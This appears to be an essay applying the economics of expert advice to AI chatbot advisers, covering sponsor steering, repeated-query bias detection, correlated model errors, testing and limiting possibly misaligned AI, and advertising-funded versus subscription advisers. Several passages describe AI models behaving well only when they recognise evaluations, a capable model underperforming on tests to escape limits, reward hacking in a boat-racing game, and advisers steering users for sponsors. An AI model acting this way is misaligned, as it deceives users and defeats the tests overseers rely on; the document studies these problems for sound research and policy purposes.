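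The tests in *Value Leakage* need no special access, but they require asking the same question many times. Suppose a model's estimates vary by about 10 percentage points from one attempt to the next, and mentioning its developer shifts them by 3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, a user would need to ask the question about 175 times with the developer mentioned and 175 times without. He can learn almost nothing from a single answer, just as the car owner could learn little about his mechanic from one engine replacement. The tests can also detect only biases that somebody has thought to test for.

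Even skilled auditors face a further problem, because models can behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. Good results may then not show how a model treats customers. Similarly, a hostile adviser in Sobel's model tells the truth while the stakes are small. Some tests plant misleading hints to see whether a model will admit to using them, but recent models often ignore the hints, which makes these tests less informative. According to Betley and colleagues, recent system cards for Claude report high honesty overall, with some exceptions related to the models' awareness of graders and evaluations. When Betley and colleagues tested the same models, they found dishonesty.

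Another difficulty for regulators checking a chatbot from outside is that, as *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) points out, its answers vary between users and sessions, so there is no fixed advertisement to inspect. Salvi and colleagues suggest that independent auditors examine system prompts as well as the models' behaviour. The prompts would reveal a sponsor's instructions, but Wu and colleagues' results for GPT-5.1 show that auditors would still have to test how the model responds to them.

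Outside firms have begun checking ChatGPT's ads, mainly for the benefit of advertisers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* describes trials in which two verification companies, DoubleVerify and IAS, help keep ads out of unsuitable conversations. These checks can give advertisers independent evidence of where their ads appeared, but users cannot learn from them whether advertising influenced the answer above an ad.

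### Cheap second opinions

Without a chatbot, a buyer often has to rely on an expert who profits from her own recommendation. Visiting a second mechanic takes time and money, and she also wants to sell a repair. A chatbot is cheap or free to ask and usually earns nothing from the repair it suggests. This resembles the separation of diagnosis from treatment, which Bester and Ouyang found always benefits the buyer.

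In the garage example, a small repair costs 35 and a large one 100, a cure is worth 130 to the car's owner, and 40% of problems are serious. Half of the mechanics are conscientious, and the others recommend the large repair to everyone. When a mechanic recommends the large repair, the problem is serious 57% of the time, so the owner does best to accept and gains 30. If he first describes the symptoms to a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, and the chatbot suggests that the problem is minor, the chance that it is serious falls to 25%. He then does better to ask for the small repair, which gains him 62.5 on average rather than 30. The chatbot contradicts the mechanic in 46% of these cases, so consulting it gains the owner about 15 on average.

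A chatbot's diagnosis would have some value at any accuracy above 57%. A chatbot that can't inspect the car may not reach that level, and a wrong self-diagnosis can be expensive, as it was in the German computer repair shops. The owner would do better to use the chatbot to question the mechanic's recommendation than to decide which repair to request at the start.

Even a biased chatbot does limited harm when it gives a second opinion. If a parts manufacturer paid to have it confirm every large repair, the owner would pay 100, the same as without it, and would lose only the benefit of a second opinion. Steering harms him most when the chatbot gives the only opinion, or when he could have chosen well by himself, as with two flights whose prices he could have compared.

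The studies that found steering also found some evidence that AI advisers help customers. The models in Wu and colleagues' study got the facts about the flights right, and most responded to what the customer could afford. Participants who chose a book with a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, though no more confident that the book suited them. OpenAI argues that advertising helps pay for a free service, so it may also extend the benefit to more people. Many of the more than one billion people who use ChatGPT each week could not easily pay a lawyer or a doctor for a second opinion.

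A user can also put the same question to a competitor's model. If Claude leans towards Anthropic, he can ask ChatGPT about an investment in Anthropic, and he can ask Claude, which carries no ads, about a product he saw advertised in ChatGPT. This protects him because different companies train and instruct the models, so he does not need to find a model that resists sponsors. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences in how persuasive their five models were. If the same sponsor paid both advisers, he would learn very little from their agreement.

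## Which results carry over to users choosing an AI adviser

An AI adviser only partly resembles the expert in the economic models, who is a single person, lives on what her customers pay and keeps much the same character from one visit to the next.

| Assumption about the expert | What depends on it | An AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| One person chooses the advice and keeps the profit | All models of hidden motives | A developer, another business and the training process may each shape the advice |
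| She wants income | Equal mark-ups, cost shares, profit floors | True of the companies, but the model earns nothing |
| She knows her motive when she sets her prices | Liu's price signals | One company charges all users the same and may earn its money elsewhere |
| Her concern for the buyer is a weight, β | Ellis and McGuire's cost share | The system may pursue something that is neither profit nor the user's benefit |
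| She distorts advice only as far as the buyer will believe it | Cheap talk | Often false in tests so far |
| Her motive lasts | Reputation | An update can change the system overnight |
| Second opinions are expensive | Honest single prices under liability | A new session or a rival model costs almost nothing |

### Whose motive is hidden

A mechanic who owns her garage decides what to recommend and keeps the profit. But a chatbot's recommendation may reflect the objectives of the developer that trained the model, those of the business that deploys it and wrote the system prompt, and an objective that training produced without either company intending it.

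The person who gives the model its task can also influence the advice. In one trial in *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a model had to advise a company on its research programme. The chief executive would get a bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $30,000 short, and cancelling the programme would save $75,000. The model's reasoning cited both the bonus and the saving. Models can openly treat such a bonus as a business reason rather than a conflict of interest, so someone who looks for signs of concealment may find none.

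Financial incentives work only on the companies behind the model. The model itself has no wage or alternative job, so it has no participation constraint. A regulator could adapt Ellis and McGuire's cost share to make a company pay part of the cost of bad advice, giving it a reason to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) points out that whoever trains an AI can raise its rewards without spending money. A health service that offers every doctor 100 overpays those who would have accepted 90, but a developer can double the reward for honest answers without overpaying anyone. But users can't set those rewards, and the developer's motives may be the ones they doubt.

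Bergemann and colleagues also note that a model's measured preferences can depend on the prompt. The "type" a user would like to know may therefore belong to the model and its instructions together.

### Objectives that β cannot describe

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. It scored highly by circling the targets without ever finishing the race. The system pursued neither profit nor anyone's benefit.

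Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare such rewards to incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify what an agent earns for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can foresee every circumstance or measure everything that matters. For the same reasons, they call faulty reward functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, a garage owner pays mechanics for completed repairs, which are easy to count. This gives the mechanics a reason to mislead customers about which repairs their cars need. The owner may do better to weaken this reward, so that it does less damage to things he can't count.

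If training rewarded a chatbot only for users' approval, no single β would fit all its answers. When users approve of the most useful answer, the chatbot would give it even if its developer lost a commission, so it would appear to have a high β. But when a patient hopes to hear that he doesn't need an operation, it might reassure him wrongly. It would then appear spiteful, because he would be worse off and nobody would profit.

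Mistakes make an AI adviser's objective even harder to infer. A chatbot that recommends an expensive laptop to a student may favour expensive laptops, or it may have mistaken the student for a film editor. *Choice via AI* (2026) shows that when an AI may misinterpret the context, its recommendations do not identify a unique set of preferences, even if they are consistent with one another.

Even a user who knew β would need more information to choose an adviser. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that the decision to delegate depends on an AI's accuracy and reach (the actions available to it) as well as its alignment. An adviser that knows the answer 95% of the time but misleads users in a tenth of those cases gives good advice about 86% of the time, more often than one that always tries to help but is right only 60% of the time.

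The assumption that advisers distort their advice strategically has also done badly in tests. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models the adviser's role in Crawford and Sobel's theory. The theory predicts that an adviser with a bias of 12 points on a scale of 100 can tell the listener at most which of two ranges contains the true figure. The models typically reported the true figure plus 12, so a listener who knows the bias can recover the true figure exactly. Across all the biases tested, their messages carried between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the theory predicts. It made little difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or the model's own payoff.

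The reasoning models could often state the correct range when the prompt included the number of ranges the theory predicts, so they had the ability to behave strategically. A real user also has to know an adviser's bias to subtract it. If half of the available advisers add nothing and half add 24 points, a user who subtracts the average of 12 will be off by 12 points every time.

### Asking the same adviser many times

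A user can question an AI adviser far more often than he could visit a mechanic. Suppose an adviser steers users in 10% of cases, and a user's checks are independent and detect steering whenever it occurs. The adviser will pass 20 checks with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and 44 checks with probability below 0.01. A user who initially thought the adviser equally likely to be honest or to steer in this way would be 89% sure of its honesty after 20 clean checks and 99% sure after 44.

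Real checks sometimes miss steering. If each one detects it only half the time, the user needs 90 clean checks instead of 44 to bring the probability below 0.01. He can detect steering most reliably on questions he can already answer, where he doesn't need advice.

Repeating one question is also a different test from asking about many topics. If the adviser steers at random, each new session is a chance to catch it. But if it always steers on one topic in ten and never on the rest, a user who asks about a single topic 44 times will still miss the steering with probability 0.9.

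Unintentional errors also repeat across a model's answers. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) explains that averaging the answers cannot remove a systematic mistake, because they all come from the same trained model. Asking a question repeatedly can still help users detect guesses, because a model's answers tend to vary when its training data contain little relevant information.

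*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) measures how often a model's most common answer to hard science questions is wrong. If every question were equally difficult and every answer independent, the most common answer would be wrong at most 0.6% of the time in three of the four tests and 8.8% of the time in the fourth. It was actually wrong 42–60% of the time. Much of the gap arises because some questions are consistently hard for the model, but a user who trusts the majority answer is still misled.

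Rival models help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on a question with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If the second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors, they are right only 86% of the time when they agree, little better than one model alone.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors overlap substantially. Its comparison included 349 models on one set of tests and 71 on another. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In a much smaller sample, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all failed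 the same six of 46 questions, and that the models tended to be confident in the errors they shared.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement among independently trained models can identify correct answers better than some models trained to check reasoning. The benefit depends on how much the models' errors differ. Even then, agreement is mainly evidence that the answer is correct. It is weaker evidence about motives, because two advisers can make the same honest mistake or take money from the same sponsor.

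A clean record may also be weak evidence about later advice. The system may have recognised that it was being checked, or the developer may have updated it since. Suppose the user is 99% sure that an adviser is honest after 44 checks, but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that an update has since given it a new objective, which is as likely to be honest as not. His confidence falls to 89%, its level after 20 checks. Companies may not notice such a change either. *TourMart* (2026) points out that travel platforms' internal rules against steering can fail unnoticed when a model changes, and that platforms can't tell from booking rates whether the system is steering customers or finding them better matches.

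### When tests can reveal or improve behaviour

Economists have begun to model what testing can achieve when an AI's objective is unknown. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) consider a person deciding whether to use an AI that may or may not be aligned with him. He can't restrict its actions, reward it or punish it, but he can test it first. If a misaligned AI knows when it is being tested, it behaves well until he deploys it, and the test is worthless.

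The result changes if the AI cannot tell a test from the real task and does not remember earlier tests. Suppose the user gains 1 from a good action in real use and loses 1 from a bad one, and a misaligned AI has the opposite payoffs. The user deploys the AI only if it behaves well in every test. A misaligned AI fails if it behaves badly in a test, but it loses 1 if it behaves well in the real task. With five tests, its best plan is to behave well about 42% of the time, which gives it only about a 1.3% chance of passing all five, whereas an aligned AI always passes.

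Chen and colleagues call this screening. Tests can also discipline a misaligned AI that has more to gain from deployment. If it gains 4 from a bad action in real use and still loses 1 from a good one, it will accept deployment even if it has to behave well 80% of the time. A person who gains 2 from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one would gain 1.4 on average from using it. To achieve this, he must run many tests and commit in advance to a deployment rule. Screening does not require such commitment, and with many tests it still works if the AI gets imperfect clues about whether a task is real.

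An ordinary user meets some of these conditions. He can start a session in which the model has no memory of the last one, and he can phrase a test question like any other. But he has little leverage over the model, because losing one user may not affect its objective. A model whose behavior doesn't depend on the consequences of failing a test would steer him during tests too, so he could detect the steering more easily but couldn't deter it.

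Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest another way to sort systems, based on how willing they are to seek human input. A badly aligned system should lose more from being corrected, so willingness to accept correction could signal alignment. They warn that counting requests would not be enough, because it also matters which decisions the system refers to people.

Bergemann and colleagues ask whether an owner should give a system more freedom when it does better in tests. They assume that a capable system can deliberately underperform but a weak one cannot fake ability. Suppose an AI agent decides how much of a budget of 100 to spend, and the right amount is equally likely to be any figure up to 100. A weak version can spend at most 80 and wants to spend 10 more than the right amount, while a strong version can spend the full 100 and wants to spend 40 more. If the owner knew which version he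 had, he would limit the strong one to 60 and set no limit on the weak one. But if he based the limits on test scores, the strong version could avoid its limit by scoring badly. When the two versions are equally common, the owner does best to limit both to about 71 regardless of their scores, so testing gains him nothing.

If the strong version were the less biased one, it would have no reason to underperform, and the owner could do as well as if he knew everything. The value of a capability test therefore depends on whether more capable systems are better or worse aligned, which the test does not measure.

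### Limiting what an adviser can change

A person who can't discover an AI's motive can still limit the damage it could do. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), Fudenberg and Liang study a hospital that asks an AI which patients to treat. Suppose 40% of patients need a treatment. Treating a patient who needs it counts as a gain of 1, and treating one who doesn't counts as a loss of 1. The hospital gives the AI a characteristic that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how that characteristic relates to need.

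At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The hospital then gains 0.4 per patient. At worst, the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. This matches the known overall rate of 40%, so the hospital doesn't detect that the report is false. It treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

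The hospital can instead use a characteristic that picks out only 19% of patients. No believable report could then persuade it to treat the other 81%, because patients in need would make up less than half of that group even if it contained all of them. The hospital can gain or lose at most 0.19. If it believes there is a 0.6 probability that the AI is aligned, it gains nothing on average with the first characteristic and 0.038 with the second.

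Frankel's quota would fail against Fudenberg and Liang's misaligned AI, which aims to do harm and would fill the quota with people who don't need the treatment. An adviser that aims only to earn commissions has no reason to do that, so Fudenberg and Liang's worst case is very pessimistic for most commercial advice.

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) examines how far a user should follow an adviser who tells the truth with a known probability and may otherwise say anything. The user best protects himself against the worst case by accepting advice at face value only if it leaves his beliefs within a certain range. Suppose he thinks his house has a 40% chance of needing a new roof, and the range runs from 20% to 70%. He accepts advice that would raise the chance to 60%. If the advice would raise it to 95%, he acts as if it were 70%. A conference version of the paper adds that he gains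 nothing by committing to this rule in advance, so an ordinary user could follow it, though he would still need to know how likely the adviser is to be truthful.

### Competition between biased advisers

Several misaligned advisers may together serve a user as well as one aligned adviser. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are three drugs, and each model values the patient's benefit plus 30 if the doctor chooses its sponsor's drug. The average of the three objectives is the patient's benefit plus 10, whichever drug she chooses, so the biases cancel out. Collina and colleagues prove that competition then lets her do as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model, provided that such a model could have led her to the best decision.

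Suppose some patients need no drug. No company sponsors a recommendation to take nothing, so all three models are biased against it, and no weighted average of their objectives removes the bias. Competition among advisers paid by commission could therefore help a buyer choose between treatments without protecting him from overtreatment.

The theory also assumes that each developer commits to how its model will converse and that the user knows this. In another version, the user evaluates all the models and then relies on the best one. He again benefits from competition, but he must be able to tell how much each model's advice would benefit him, which buyers of credence goods usually cannot do.

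### A subscription adviser and a commission-funded one

A user needs advice on repairs and can choose between two AI advisers. One costs 120 a year and takes no money from sellers. The other is free and earns 10% of what he spends. As in the garage example, a small repair costs 35 and a large one 100, and the problem is serious with probability α = 0.4. We assume that the advisers are equally good at diagnosis, that the user follows their advice, and that only the free one steers him.

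| Share of minor problems for which the free adviser recommends the large repair | Average loss per repair | Repairs a year needed to justify the subscription |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.90 | 31 |
| 50% | 19.50 | 7 |
| 100% | 39.00 | 4 |

Someone with two repairs a year should use the free adviser even if it always steers, as long as he would otherwise have no useful advice. When the stakes are higher, as with surgery or a pension, a single decision might justify the subscription.

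The result on equal mark-ups applies directly to the companies. The subscription company earns the same whatever its model recommends, including no repair. The commission company earns 10 on a large repair, 3.50 on a small one and nothing if the user buys nothing. A flat commission of 5 on either repair would remove its reason to prefer the large one, but it would still have a reason to recommend some repair. The subscription also separates diagnosis from treatment, but a company that wants renewals may train its model to please users rather than help them.

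The theory of commissions needs some changes to fit AI advisers. In Inderst and Ottaviani's formula, steering increases with the commission, which may describe how a company decides to train or instruct its model. But once the company has written the instructions, their wording may matter more than the size of the commission, as it seemed to in the tests of sponsored flights. A user therefore can't assume that a model steers less at a 2% commission than at 10%.

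The results on reputation also need adjusting. Millions of people use the same AI adviser, so researchers could pool its recommendations and detect patterns that no single customer would see. But the subscription company markets its adviser as independent, and may want to avoid looking biased towards expensive repairs. Like Ely and Välimäki's honest mechanic, it could make its model recommend too few of them, a bias that users would be less likely to suspect.

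The commission company has the opposite problem, because users may distrust even its good advice. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a finding by Farmer and Harding that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products an AI recommends, compared with products a person recommends. Users may also tell such an adviser less. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites a survey of 1,000 Americans in which 27% said that advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation in an AI assistant. An adviser that knows less about a user's problem will diagnose it less accurately, even if it never steers the user.

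Liu's price signals fail here because the subscription price is the same for every user and depends on what else the company sells. Ji and colleagues model a monopolist that offers plans with and without advertising. Suppose a user values the ad-free plan at 30 a month, and a plan with some ads, priced at 8, is worth 18 to him. The company can charge him at most 20 for the ad-free plan before he switches. If more ads reduce the value of the other plan to 14, the company can charge 24 for the same ad-free service. He can't infer from the higher price whether the ad-free advice is honest. He can't infer it from a price of zero either, since the company might be funded by commissions, investors or sales of another product.

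Contract menus also fail for the user because he can't offer the companies a choice of contracts, and profit floors fail because a developer with rich investors can lose money for years. A regulator could still impose liability on both companies, provided someone can later show that the advice was wrong.

A user with access to both advisers can allow for the direction of the free one's bias. When the free adviser recommends the small repair, its owner earns less, so the user has little reason to suspect steering, although the diagnosis may still be wrong. When it recommends the large repair, he should ask the subscription adviser. If the free adviser steers in half of minor cases, it will recommend the large repair 70% of the time, and three in seven of those recommendations will be unnecessary.
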